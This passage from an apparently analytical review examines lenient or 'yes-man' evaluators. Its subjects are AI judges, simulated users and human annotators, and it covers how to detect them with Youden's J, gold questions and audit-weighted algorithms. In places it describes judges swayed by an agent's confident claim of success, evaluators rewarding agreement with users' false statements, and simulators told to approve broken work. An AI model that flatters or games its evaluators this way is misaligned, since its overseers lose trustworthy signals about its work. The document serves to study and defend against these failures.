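Across all 27 judges, wrong approvals outnumbered wrong rejections three to one, and about two to one among the strongest. *SLMJury* (2026) found a similar bias toward approval in small models that judged answers to maths and reasoning questions, where 60–65% of the best three judges' errors were wrong approvals. In *OSReward*, a majority vote of the top three judges beat the best single judge by only about a point, even though at least one judge in the pool was right in 99% of cases. Cost also matters, since running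 Claude Opus 4.8 over the full set once cost about $100, and training can need millions of verdicts.

Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, used Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna to check a grammar benchmark made of sentence pairs, with one sentence in each pair labelled acceptable. About 20 people had judged each of 348 English pairs, and in 19 pairs at most half of them chose the labelled sentence. When asked to pick the better sentence, the models agreed with the human majority on 94–95% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they disagreed with the label in only 9–20% of the pairs where people rejected it, compared with 47% for a single person. The reported figures imply a J of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 for the models and about a third for one person.

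Nineteen pairs are very few, and on a larger French benchmark the gap was much smaller, with the models at 38–46% and one person at 50%. The study's other result is better supported. Tang and Qu had Gemini rate the sentences and removed every pair where it didn't rate the intended sentence higher. This raised the scores of ten other language models by 5.6 points more than removing pairs at random did. The filter removed many sound items that language models tend to get wrong, so the benchmark became easier for the kind of system it was meant to test.

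Recent judges look better when they compare two answers. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6% of their verdicts beyond chance, compared with 37% and 21% for two older judges. Claiming that most people preferred the worse answer also had little effect on the new judges, though an emotional tone or an invented citation could still sway them.

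Deference to the crowd can return when developers switch to a cheaper judge. The false claim about popular opinion changed 6% of Qwen3.8-27B's verdicts, but it changed 26% and 27% of the verdicts from two low-cost judges that are built on that model and return probabilities instead of text. None of these tests can measure leniency, because they are all comparisons.

### Why a judge approves bad work

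A judge may approve a bad answer because its standard is too low, it accepts the author's account, it favours work like its own, or it can't find the error. All four causes produce the same high approval rate but need different remedies, and *Beyond Consensus* doesn't distinguish between them.

An experimenter can show that a low standard is to blame by changing the judge's instructions while keeping the work the same. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) did this with answers to questions about videos. When the examples in the judge's prompt were balanced between "yes" and "no", its approval rate stayed within 2.5 points of the human consensus. When most of the examples were approvals, the rate rose to 29.5 points above the consensus on one set of questions and 19.5 on another. An equal skew towards rejection had almost no effect. The answers were the same throughout, so the extra approvals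 came from the prompt. The choice of example could also have affected the results of *Beyond Consensus*, where Jain and colleagues used a prompt with one worked example, which began with a piece of valid feedback, and didn't test others.

Evidence that judges defer to the agent they are evaluating is harder to interpret. Removing the agent's written reasoning and actions from the recordings in *OSReward* changed 22.7% of verdicts, while changing which screenshots the judge saw made little difference. Sun and colleagues conclude that judges rely on the agent's account, so a confident claim of success can fool them. But accuracy fell by 7.2 points without the text, so the text also contained useful information. Editing only the agent's final claim would be a better test of deference.

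The judges in Tang and Qu's experiment didn't know which sentence the benchmark called acceptable, which largely rules out deference. When the researchers revealed the label and asked whether native speakers would agree with it, the models caught more of the bad English pairs (28–40%) but also wrongly flagged more good ones. Their misses therefore look more like a shared blind spot, or perhaps memory of a public benchmark, than deference.

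*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) separated a judge's preference for its own model family from general leniency. Claude Opus 4.8 gave higher scores than GPT-5.5 to customer-service agents of every make, so its high scores for Claude agents could have been general leniency. The researchers therefore compared the gap between the two judges' scores on Claude agents with the gap on all other agents. The gap on Claude agents was 0.75 points larger on a seven-point scale. This comparison removes any leniency that applies equally to all agents, but it can't show which judge caused the difference, since GPT-5.5 may have been too hard on Claude agents.

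The same study compared AI judges' scores with the results of a program that checked whether each agent had done what the customer needed. One judge saw only the conversation and rated how satisfied the customer would feel. Given one successful and one failed conversation, it scored the successful one higher 49% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Another judge also saw the task and the agent's actions in the company's systems, and was told to put policy and results first. It scored the successful conversation higher 73% of the time. Since the instructions and the evidence changed together, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

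People who rated satisfaction did no better. A panel of three was satisfied with 40 of 150 conversations, and the agent had failed in 23 of those. The panel was satisfied with 27% of the successes and 27% of the failures, which gives a J of zero. Its ratings were uninformative even though the raters were not yes-men and turned down most of the conversations.

AI judges do well when the differences are large and they have the relevant evidence. In *GAUGE*, the better-informed judge's ranking of 25 agent versions closely matched the program's, with a correlation of 0.94. But among agents of nearly equal quality, it chose the worse one 31% of the time, and averaging four judges gave the same rate. A reference answer should also help, because the judge then has to notice a mismatch instead of finding the error unaided.

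### Simulated users who are easily satisfied

Developers also use models to simulate users. A simulated user makes requests, reacts to an agent's work and decides when to stop, so it acts as an evaluator even if nobody asks it for a score.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The same agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users, who volunteered more information and complained less. A program determined success, so the difference came from easier customers rather than lenient grading. GPT-5.1 did grade more leniently when rating how human the agent seemed, scoring it about a point higher than people did on a short scale, but it rated task completion slightly lower. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), changing only the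 model that played the user moved an agent's success rate by almost 9 percentage points.

The people in these comparisons were also role-playing. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) instead used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. At several points in a conversation, a model wrote the customer's next message, and another model classified both that message and the real one. Among customers who never bought anything, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones.

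Telling the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient cut its average bias to a fifth of its previous level, but made it too reluctant when playing people who did go on to buy. The simulated customers were harder to please, but the difference between buyers and those who left hardly changed, so the simulator was no better at showing who would leave.

Simulators built on newer models can still give praise too easily. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a simulated user wants a name, logo, description and banner for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered the image files, and another delivered only text prompts for making them elsewhere. The simulated user called both packages "perfect".

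The researchers then told simulated users to approve broken work, and tested whether existing measures of simulator quality could detect this. The best measure in one published set, VISTA, nearly always scored these yes-men above ordinary simulated users. The researchers' own measure, which compares how often simulated and real users make each kind of request or complaint, detected the yes-men when they made up the whole population but not when they made up half of it. All four published sets of measures also failed to detect simulated users told to favour one agent. The researchers detected that favouritism by comparing the simulated users' ranking of the agents with a separate reference ranking.

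## Testing an evaluator against known answers

A tester can find out whether an evaluator is a yes-man by giving it work of known quality. An evaluator whose approval depends on quality will approve good items more often than bad ones, while a yes-man will approve both about equally often.

### Estimating J from a small table

Suppose a tester gives an evaluator 100 answers in random order, 50 good and 50 bad, without saying which are which. The evaluator's verdicts, invented for this example, form a two-by-two table.

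| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Bad answers | 38 | 12 | 50 |
| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

The true positive rate is 48/50, or 0.96, and the false positive rate is 38/50, or 0.76. Youden's index, J, is therefore 0.20. To get the covariance, compare the share of answers that are both good and approved, 0.48, with the share expected if approval had nothing to do with quality, 0.50 × 0.86 = 0.43. The difference is 0.05. The correlation divides this by the two standard deviations. With $g$ for the share of good answers and $A$ for the share approved,

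$$\text{correlation} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}}{\sqrt{g(1-g)\,A(1-A)}} = \frac{0.05}{\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.1204}} \approx 0.29.$$

J is the best of these measures for comparing evaluators, because it doesn't depend on the share of good answers in the test. If 90% of the answers had been good and the evaluator had kept the same two approval rates, J would still be 0.20, but the covariance would fall to 0.018 and the correlation to 0.25.

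A test is only a sample, so the estimate needs a confidence interval. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adjust each of a judge's two rates by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which stops a short test from producing a rate of exactly 0 or 1 with no apparent uncertainty. Here the adjusted rates are 49/52 and 39/52, and their difference is 0.19. Its standard error is

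$$\sqrt{\frac{0.942 \times 0.058}{52} + \frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{52}} \approx 0.068,$$

so the 95% interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.33. This evaluator isn't a pure yes-man, but isn't far from one. Had the test contained only ten good answers and ten bad ones, with ten and eight approvals, J would again be 0.20, but the interval would run from −0.12 to 0.46. That would fit both a yes-man and a moderately useful judge.

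When an evaluator approves everything, correlation is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero, but J can still be calculated. If the evaluator had approved all 100 answers, J would be 0, with an adjusted interval from −0.05 to 0.05, which is strong evidence of a yes-man. The bootstrap, another common way to get an interval, fails in this case. It recalculates J on many random resamples of the test items, but every resample of an all-approving record gives exactly 0, so the interval has no width.

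### Why agreement with the truth misleads

A yes-man can match the known answers more often than an honest judge does. If 90% of the items are good, a yes-man who approves everything matches the answer 90% of the time. An honest judge who is right about 85% of the good items and 85% of the bad ones matches it only 85% of the time. The yes-man's J is 0, and the honest judge's is 0.70.

The same trap appears in real data. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes two AI judges that Meta tested on 1,000 answers, 83 of which broke a safety rule. The last row of the table adds a hypothetical judge that approves every answer.

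| Judge | Violations caught, of 83 | Acceptable answers flagged, of 917 | Accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 63 | 133 | 84.7% | 0.61 |
| B | 47 | 69 | 89.5% | 0.49 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 91.7% | 0 |

Accuracy ranks the three judges in the reverse order of J. The F1 score also ranks B above A. Another drawback of F1 is that it depends on which class the tester calls "positive". The judge that approves everything has an F1 of 0 if violations are the positive class and 0.96 if acceptable answers are.

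Collot and colleagues recommend reporting balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on good items and on bad ones. It equals $(J+1)/2$, so it ranks judges just as J does, with 0.5 meaning no information. For graded scores, the equivalent is the chance that a randomly chosen good item scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, counting ties as half, so an evaluator who gives everything five stars gets 0.5.

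In 100,000 simulated contests between three judges, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the best at ranking a set of models in 75% of contests, compared with 68% for the judge with the highest accuracy and 62% for the one with the highest F1. The size of this advantage may differ in practice, because the simulation drew each judge's rates at random, which made half of the judges worse than chance.

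Eighty-three violations are too few to be sure that judge A is the right choice, though Collot and colleagues treat it as such. If the two judges' errors are independent, the gap of 0.12 between their J values has a 95% interval from about −0.02 to 0.27. A developer may also have reasons to choose the judge with the lower J. For example, a judge that screens dangerous actions might need to catch nearly all of them, even if it also raises many false alarms.

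### Planting failures in the test

A yes-man differs from a reliable evaluator in how it responds to bad work, so the test has to include some. The next table shows how likely different evaluators are to approve several bad items in a row, assuming independent errors.

| Evaluator | Approves bad items | Approves 3 in a row | Approves 10 in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest judge | 15% | 0.3% | Under 0.001% |
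| Lenient judge | 75% | 42% | 6% |
| Yes-man | 98% | 94% | 82% |

Three bad items are enough to separate a yes-man from the honest judge. If one evaluator in ten is a yes-man and the rest are honest judges, an evaluator who approves all three has about a 97% chance of being a yes-man. Separating a yes-man from the lenient judge, who still catches a quarter of the bad work, takes ten or more bad items.

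A tester who draws items at random gets few failures. If 10% of the work is bad, a random sample of 30 items contains three bad ones on average but has a 41% chance of containing fewer. The tester needs 61 items to be 95% sure of getting at least three, and someone has to establish the right answer for each item. Planting three known failures avoids most of that work. The test still needs some good items, because an evaluator who rejects everything would catch every planted failure.

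With a larger budget, the tester can choose the mix of good and bad items that measures J most precisely. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot with about ten items of each kind, followed by more of whichever kind adds most to the uncertainty. They do this to estimate a model's accuracy, but similar reasoning applies to J. The best number of items of each kind is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the evaluator's approval rate for that kind. The typical judge in *Beyond Consensus* approved about 96% of valid feedback and 75% of invalid feedback. For a judge like that, the best mix is about 69% bad items.

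Choosing the mix of valid and invalid items can make a test of the same size much more precise. In the data that Jain and colleagues collected for that study, about 7.5% of the items were invalid, so 200 random items would include about 15 invalid ones and measure J to within about 0.22. A test with 138 invalid items and 62 valid ones would measure it to within 0.09.

Planted failures also have to resemble the failures the evaluator needs to catch. The crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' study reliably noticed answers to the wrong prompt but missed most of the factual errors in confident texts. They would have had an excellent J on a test that planted only mismatched answers.

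### Gold questions and spammer scores

Crowdsourcing companies, which pay large numbers of people online to label data, have tested workers this way for years. They mix *gold questions*, which are items with known answers, into ordinary work. In *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, Le, Edmonds and colleagues describe a system that trains workers first and then gives them occasional gold questions. Continuing to test workers after training makes sense because the quality of their work can change. *The crowd is made of people*, an account of large-scale labelling for Microsoft's search engine Bing, reports effects of fatigue, task switching, time of day and day of the week.

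When a worker can answer only a limited number of questions, each gold question helps the company measure the worker better but takes the place of an item the company needs answered. *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* analyses this tradeoff.

Once a company has the results, it has to turn them into a score. Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, define a spammer as an annotator whose chance of giving a label doesn't depend on the true label. They have in mind people who label at random without looking, but a yes-man fits the definition exactly. Their spammer score is

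$$S = (\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR})^2 = J^2,$$

which, despite its name, is near 0 for a spammer and 1 for a perfect annotator. Squaring J gives an annotator who reverses every label a score of 1 too. Raykar and Yu do this on purpose, because reversed labels are still informative. A developer who has gold questions should still look at the sign of J before using an annotator's labels as rewards.

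The score also extends to more than two categories. For $C$ categories, let $\alpha_{ck}$ be the chance that the annotator gives label $k$ to an item whose true category is $c$. Then

$$S = \frac{1}{C(C-1)} \sum_{c<c'} \sum_k (\alpha_{ck} - \alpha_{c'k})^2.$$

This score compares how the annotator labels items from each pair of true categories. Suppose the categories are "good", "acceptable" and "bad". An annotator who calls everything good labels all three categories the same way and scores 0. One who recognises bad items perfectly but calls everything else good scores 0.67, because they fail only to distinguish good from acceptable.

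Raykar and Yu also give an algorithm that estimates these scores from how annotators agree with each other. It doesn't need gold questions, but it can use known answers where they exist. In their simulations, rare categories were a problem because they had too few examples to measure how annotators handled them.

Li and Liu (2015), in *Cheaper and Better*, use gold questions to decide which workers to hire. For two categories, they rate each worker by $(2w-1)^2$, where $w$ is the worker's accuracy. This equals $J^2$ if the worker is equally accurate on both kinds of item. Luck inflates the rating when there are few questions. Someone who answers ten questions by tossing a coin gets an average rating of 0.1 instead of 0, so Li and Liu subtract a correction for the uncertainty in $w$. They then choose the group with the highest combined rating, which is the sum of its workers' ratings divided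 by the square root of its size. Three workers who are right 90% of the time have a combined rating of 1.11, but adding twenty who are right 60% of the time lowers it to 0.57. In simulations with 31 workers and ten gold questions, this rule always picked fewer than ten workers, and their combined answers were more accurate than those of larger groups.

However, the rule uses raw accuracy, so the base-rate trap still applies. If nine of the ten gold questions have "good" as the answer, a yes-man gets nine right and receives a corrected rating of 0.60, the same as an excellent worker who makes one mistake. With five good items and five bad ones, the yes-man's rating is −0.11, and the rule would exclude them.

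AI developers have used similar screens. According to its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, OpenAI asked candidate annotators to flag sensitive text and rank model answers, then compared their choices with its own researchers'. It aimed for about 75% agreement on each task. A candidate who never flagged anything would still reach 75% on the flagging task if no more than a quarter of the texts were sensitive. The ranking task doesn't have this weakness, because a candidate can't approve every answer, but it measures agreement with the researchers' preferences as well as competence.

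### Children and indiscriminate praise

Even young children seem able to use known outcomes to judge an evaluator. *Young children use statistical evidence to infer the informativeness of praise* (Asaba, Hembacher and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 80 four- and five-year-olds. The children first had to show they could tell a neat tracing of a shape from a poor one. They then watched two videos. In each, a teacher looked at six tracings by a boy called Johnny, three good and three bad.

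One teacher said "Wow, that's great!" about all six items. The other said it only about the good ones and called the bad ones "okay" in an equally friendly tone. The first teacher's J is therefore 0 and the second's is 1. The test included three bad items, so an honest judge would be very unlikely to praise all three.

Every child had also made two tracings, which the experimenter had put into envelopes. The experimenter told half of the children that each teacher had looked at one of their tracings and called it great. When asked which tracing was their best, 72.5% of these children chose the one that the selective teacher had praised. The tracings stayed hidden, so the children could judge only from the teachers' praise and perhaps some memory of their own work. The researchers asked the other half which teacher was trying to be nice, and 82.5% chose the one who had praised everything.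 Among 86 adults who answered both questions about a child's tracings, the figures were 87% and 93%.

The selective teacher also praised less often, so the children might have trusted whichever teacher was less generous. To check this, the researchers ran a second experiment in which both teachers praised three of six tracings, but one praised the three good ones and the other praised the three bad ones. 75% of 24 four-year-olds and 90% of 91 adults chose the tracing praised by the teacher who had praised good work.

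This shows that children notice whether praise matches quality. It doesn't fully settle why they discounted the indiscriminate teacher in the first experiment, because the second experiment replaced that teacher with an inverted one, whose J is −1. A cleaner comparison would use four good tracings and four bad ones, with a teacher who praises two of each. That teacher would have a J of 0 but give no more praise than one who praises only the four good tracings.

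The task was also easier than most real cases because the tracings were plainly good or bad and the children were judging praise of someone else's work. Asaba and colleagues note that children tend to be optimistic about their own abilities, which might make it harder to discount praise for work they can see. They add that people sometimes want encouragement more than an accurate verdict.

### A pass on one set of items may not transfer

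An evaluator who does well on the test items may do badly on others. GPT-4o, for example, was a useful judge of the full set of recordings in *OSReward* but had a J close to zero on the hard ones.

Fiedler (2026) found in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that a judge's J can also change with the subject and with the model that wrote the answers. The table shows how well one AI judge, Mistral Large, marked two small models' answers to exam questions, with 95% bootstrap intervals in brackets.

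| Subject | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.40 (0.30 to 0.49) | 0.52 (0.42 to 0.61) |
| Biology | 0.09 (−0.06 to 0.25) | 0.38 (0.28 to 0.49) |

A developer who tested this judge only on maths would not learn that its verdicts on Gemma's biology answers were nearly uninformative. The difference between the models also distorts comparisons between them. Applying one correction for the judge's errors to both models made Gemma look 33 percentage points less accurate than Qwen in biology (interval 19 to 49 points), when it was actually 4.8 points more accurate.

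Lee and colleagues show that a judge's measured rates can safely carry over to new material if its errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference with its interval. This check can catch the problem in biology, but passing it doesn't guarantee that a shared correction is accurate. In maths, the interval for the difference included zero, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were almost exactly level.

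A safer method starts from each model's share of good answers among the human-labelled items and uses the judge only to refine that figure. As J approaches zero, the method gives the judge's verdicts less weight. In Fiedler's biology comparison, the method correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, estimating it at about 14 points.

An evaluator who rewards agreement can also score well if the user is right in most of the gold questions. Take the evaluator described earlier, who approves 95% of answers that agree with the user and 30% of those that don't. If the user is right in 90% of the gold questions, and half the answers to each kind of question agree with the user, J is 0.52 overall but −0.65 on the questions where the user is wrong. The test therefore needs enough questions in which the user states something false, and the tester should calculate J for those separately.

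Adding random gold questions helps only slowly when misleading situations are rare. Ghasemi and Crowley prove that the expected number of rounds needed to detect a misleading majority of evaluators grows in inverse proportion to how often those situations arise. If such situations make up 1% of the work, 100 random gold questions will contain about one. A tester who suspects a particular topic can write questions for it directly, and a learner can use occasional audits during training to keep adjusting its trust in evaluators.

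### When the answer key is wrong or doesn't exist

Even factual gold questions sometimes have the wrong answer attached. Suppose half of the items are good, and the key mislabels a share $e$ of both the good and the bad ones, in a way that has nothing to do with the evaluator's mistakes. The measured J is then

$$J_{\text{measured}} = (1-2e)\,J.$$

If a random tenth of the answer key is wrong, an honest evaluator's J falls from 0.70 to 0.56, while a yes-man's stays at 0. Random errors in the key can therefore make a good evaluator look worse, but they can't make a yes-man look informative. Misconceptions that the evaluator shares with the people who wrote the key are more dangerous, because the test counts the resulting mistakes as correct.

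Questions of value may have no correct answer key. Lee and colleagues assume that people either don't disagree or have settled their disagreements by an agreed procedure. Suppose a company's staff prefer gentle answers to questions about grief, and an annotator consistently prefers blunt ones. If the key is based on the staff's preferences, the annotator may have a J of −0.8 on those items. If the annotator also has a J of 0.8 on factual items, and the test has equal numbers of each, the overall J is 0. A company that saw only the overall J would dismiss a careful annotator as uninformative.

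The two-by-two tables for the separate kinds of item would show that this annotator rejects many answers in a pattern, whereas a yes-man rejects almost none of either kind. A developer can use factual gold questions to check whether an annotator reads the answers and notices errors, and so decide whose feedback to keep without penalising unusual values.

But a good J on facts doesn't show that the annotator's verdicts on values are informative. Someone might check every date and figure and then approve any tone or moral stance. Only tests that don't need known answers could reveal this, such as asking the annotator to judge two responses that take opposite positions. An annotator who approves both may still have a reason, such as finding both defensible.

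## Learning whom to trust from occasional audits

A developer can use known answers to choose evaluators before training starts. A learner can also use them during training, by changing each evaluator's influence whenever an audit shows how good an action really was. Ghasemi and Crowley propose two algorithms that do this. The first, in their February paper, gives each evaluator a single weight, and the second, in their March paper, varies the weight with the situation.

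### One weight for each evaluator

Epistemic Source Alignment (ESA) starts with equal weights that add up to 1. After each action, every evaluator gives a score, and the learner trains on the weighted average. On a small random share of steps, the learner also gets an audit, a trusted value $z$ for the action, such as the known penalty for breaking a safety rule. ESA then multiplies the weight of evaluator $m$, who gave the score $y_m$, by

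$$e^{-\eta\,|y_m - z|}$$

and rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1 again. The rate $\eta$ controls how fast trust changes.

Suppose two evaluators are honest and eight are biased, the biased scores are always 0.5 further from the audit than the honest scores, and $\eta$ is 0.5. Together, the biased evaluators start with four times the weight of the honest ones, and each audit multiplies that ratio by $e^{-0.25}$, or about 0.78.

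| Audits so far | Biased weight ÷ honest weight | Biased share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 80% |
| 6 | 0.89 | 47% |
| 12 | 0.20 | 17% |
| 18 | 0.044 | 4.3% |
| 24 | 0.0099 | 0.98% |

It takes 24 audits to push the biased evaluators' share of the weight below 1%, or about 240 steps if the learner audits one step in ten. The learner may start choosing correctly much sooner. In the running example, agreeing with a false statement scores higher than correcting it only while the biased evaluators hold more than three-quarters of the weight. Two audits bring their share down to 71%.

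Ghasemi and Crowley prove a general version of this calculation. After $n$ audits, the biased share is at most

$$\frac{\text{number of biased evaluators}}{\text{number of honest evaluators}} \times e^{-\eta\gamma n},$$

where $\gamma$ is the gap in error. (The paper writes the bound in terms of time, but the weights change only at audits.) The result doesn't need an honest majority. With one honest evaluator among a hundred, 37 audits would be enough at the same rate and gap. It does need a condition called informational dominance, which means that even the least accurate honest evaluator is closer to the audits, on average, than the most accurate biased one.

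ESA is slow to adapt when evaluators change, because each evaluator's weight depends on its total error over all past audits. If the honest and biased evaluators swapped roles after 1,000 audits, the learner would need another 1,000 audits before it gave an evaluator from each group equal weight.

### Tests with a biased majority

Ghasemi and Crowley tested ESA in three simulated settings where 80% of the evaluators were biased. The first was the grid described earlier, in which the biased evaluators overrated a candy square and understated the danger of lava. The audits covered only lava and gave its true value of −50. Learners that used the mean or median of the scores headed for the candy, while ESA learned to avoid the lava and reach the goal.

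This was an easy test because the biased evaluators scored lava at −1, which is 49 points too high. With $\eta$ at 0.5, a single audited step into lava cuts their weight relative to the honest evaluators by a factor of more than 40 billion. But the learner can audit a step into lava only after taking it. Since it audits one step in ten, it would step into lava about ten times on average by the time it first audited one of those steps.

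ESA also succeeded only because the same evaluators lied about both squares. If they had lied only about the candy, no audit would have contradicted them, and they would have kept 80% of the weight.

In the second test, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper had to learn to move forward. The true reward rises with its speed, but the biased evaluators report the negative of its speed. The average score therefore falls by 0.6 for each unit of speed ($0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$), and a learner that uses the average stands still. With ESA, the robot reached a speed above 2, about as fast as a robot trained on the true reward.

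The paper's appendix lists the latent reward as the audit signal for the Hopper test, with audits on 10% of steps. This conflicts with the paper's general description of audits as simple checks of facts or safety rules, which it stresses are different from the latent reward. Another part of the appendix describes a cruder check of whether effort produces movement. If the list is right, the learner saw about 5,000 true rewards in 50,000 steps and could have trained on those directly. The paper doesn't compare ESA with that option.

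The third test was a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of actions. It had ten actions, ten evaluators and 5,000 rounds. The growth of ESA's latent regret slowed over time, while regret grew at a constant rate for a learner using Dawid–Skene, a 1979 method that estimates annotators' error rates from how they agree with each other. A learner that imitated the majority earned an average reward of about 0.94, compared with 2.13 for ESA.

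Ghasemi and Crowley also varied the share of biased evaluators in this setting. With no biased evaluators, ESA had slightly more regret than the alternatives. Dawid–Skene did very well at 20%, began to do worse at 40%, and failed at 60%, while ESA still worked at 80%.

When all the evaluators were biased, every method failed. Ghasemi and Crowley say ESA fails safely, with every weight falling to zero and the learner behaving randomly. But the weights in their algorithm can't all fall to zero, because it rescales them to add up to 1. If all ten evaluators are equally wrong, each keeps a weight of 0.1, and the learner trains on their average, as a naive learner would. A developer who wants a safe failure needs an extra rule, such as ignoring all feedback when even the most accurate evaluator's average error is above some limit.

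In another test, biased evaluators adjusted their scores to win back influence and ended up nearly honest. The paper also proves that an evaluator can't keep its influence if its bias is more than twice the typical error of the audits. When audits are noisy, a harmful bias can fall within that limit. If audits are off by 0.4 on average, the theorem doesn't rule out evaluators who add 0.8 to agreeing answers, as in the running example.

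### When yes-men look accurate

ESA rewards evaluators for scoring close to the audit, whether or not their scores vary with quality. A yes-man's score is close to the audit whenever the action is good, so the base-rate trap from the previous section also applies, and it gets worse as the learner improves.

In that section's example, where 90% of the actions are good, the honest judge makes 15 mistakes in 100 audits and the yes-man makes 10. If they start with equal weights and $\eta$ is 0.5, the yes-man ends up with about 12 times ($e^{2.5}$) the judge's weight. The judge then has only 8% of the weight, so the learner will be slow to learn anything new.

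Random errors also count against honest evaluators. In the running example, where ratings have a standard deviation of 1, an honest evaluator is off by 0.8 on average. A yes-man who always gives a rating of 1.0 is exactly right about corrections and off by 0.6 on agreeing answers. ESA would therefore come to prefer the yes-man whichever kind of answer it audited.

To avoid the base-rate trap, a developer could weight evaluators by their balanced accuracy, which is 85% for the honest judge and 50% for the yes-man. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) use a similar score for people who compare two responses. They average each person's accuracy over the three possible true answers: the first response is better, the second is better, or they tie. Someone who always gives the same answer scores one-third, however common that answer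 is. Huang and colleagues estimate the scores from agreement between annotators, but a developer could calculate them from audits.

Another option is to compare rankings, which doesn't penalise honest evaluators for being harsh or lenient. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, consider a manager who wants to find the best items in a large collection. Many people rate the items, but only a minority may be reliable, and the rest can collude. The method estimates which items each rater would put in a top group of set size. Reliable raters choose similar groups and so form a large cluster. If a fifth of the raters are reliable, there can be at most five separate clusters of that size, and the manager rates some items personally to decide which cluster to trust. A yes-man gains no influence by giving everything full marks, because the top group has a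 fixed size.

The number of items the manager has to rate doesn't depend on how many raters or items there are. But the method may require far too many ratings from each rater. If a fifth of the raters are reliable and the manager wants the best tenth of the items, with an average quality within 0.1 of the ideal, the formula gives more than 12 million ratings per rater, ignoring constant factors. Steinhardt and colleagues say this requirement probably isn't the lowest possible. Their theorem shows that a reliable minority can be enough, but it doesn't show that the method is practical.

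### Evaluators who are reliable only in some situations

A single weight doesn't suit contextual liars. Ghasemi and Crowley's March algorithm, CESA-LinUCB, learns where each evaluator can be trusted. In every round, it goes through these steps:

1. The learner sees a description of the situation as a list of numbers. For each evaluator, a trust model turns this into a score between 0 and 1, the estimated chance that the evaluator is reliable here.
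2. The learner picks the action with the highest optimistic estimate, which is its predicted reward plus a bonus for uncertainty.
3. The evaluators score the action. The learner updates its reward estimates, giving each score a weight equal to that evaluator's trust.
4. In a random share of rounds, an audit reports whether the action was good. The algorithm labels an evaluator reliable in this situation if the evaluator's score was close to the audit, and adjusts the trust model to fit.

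Suppose one honest evaluator has a trust score of 0.95, and eight contextual liars are honest about arithmetic but lie about politics. If each liar had a single trust score of 0.5, the liars would hold 81% of the weight on political questions, enough to make agreement win in the running example. If the algorithm instead learns separate scores for each liar, 0.95 on arithmetic and 0.05 on politics, their weight on political questions falls to 30%, while their honest judgments on arithmetic still count almost fully.

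The algorithm doesn't use the information in inverted scores. Hosseini and colleagues' signed trust values do, but they rely on an honest majority and don't vary with the situation. A method that learned signed trust from audits, separately for each situation, could use a consistent liar's feedback everywhere.

Ghasemi and Crowley tested CESA-LinUCB on a simulated problem with five actions, ten evaluators and situations described by 20 numbers.

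| Evaluators | Behaviour | Weight the algorithm learned |
|---|---|---|
| 20% honest | Report the latent reward with random errors | Most of the total, from early on |
| 30% contextual liars | Truthful in half of the possible situations, inverted in the other half | Intermediate, rising and falling with the situation |
| 50% yes-men | Report about 1.0 for every action | Background level |

The algorithm's latent regret levelled off near 100. Regret kept growing for an ordinary learner that trusted everyone equally, and grew faster for one that used the median.

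With this mix of evaluators, the mean and median rank actions correctly in some situations, although the paper calls both of them, and majority vote, misleading "by construction". When the liars tell the truth, half the panel scores honestly and the other half scores everything 1.0. The mean and median are then both 0.95 for an action worth 0.9 and 0.55 for one worth 0.1. Both fail when all three liars invert the reward, as in the earlier example.

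Ghasemi and Crowley attribute the median's poor result to their theorem that feedback alone isn't enough to identify the best action. But that theorem sets the same minimum regret for every method that doesn't use audits, so it doesn't explain why the median did worse than trusting all evaluators equally.

When fewer than about 1% of rounds were audited, the trust models didn't settle. Results improved steeply as the share rose to about 5% and changed little after that. If these runs lasted 5,000 rounds, as the paper's tests of longer descriptions did, 1% is 50 audits and 5% is 250. Fifty would be very few for learning how an evaluator's reliability depends on 20 numbers. The 5% figure may not apply to other problems, because a longer run would collect the same number of audits at a lower rate, and a more complicated pattern of lying would need more audits.

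### The guarantee and its assumptions

Ghasemi and Crowley prove that, with high probability, the algorithm's latent regret after $T$ rounds is at most

$$\tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{T\,d_{VC}}{p}}\right) + \tilde O\big(d\sqrt{T}\big) + \epsilon T.$$

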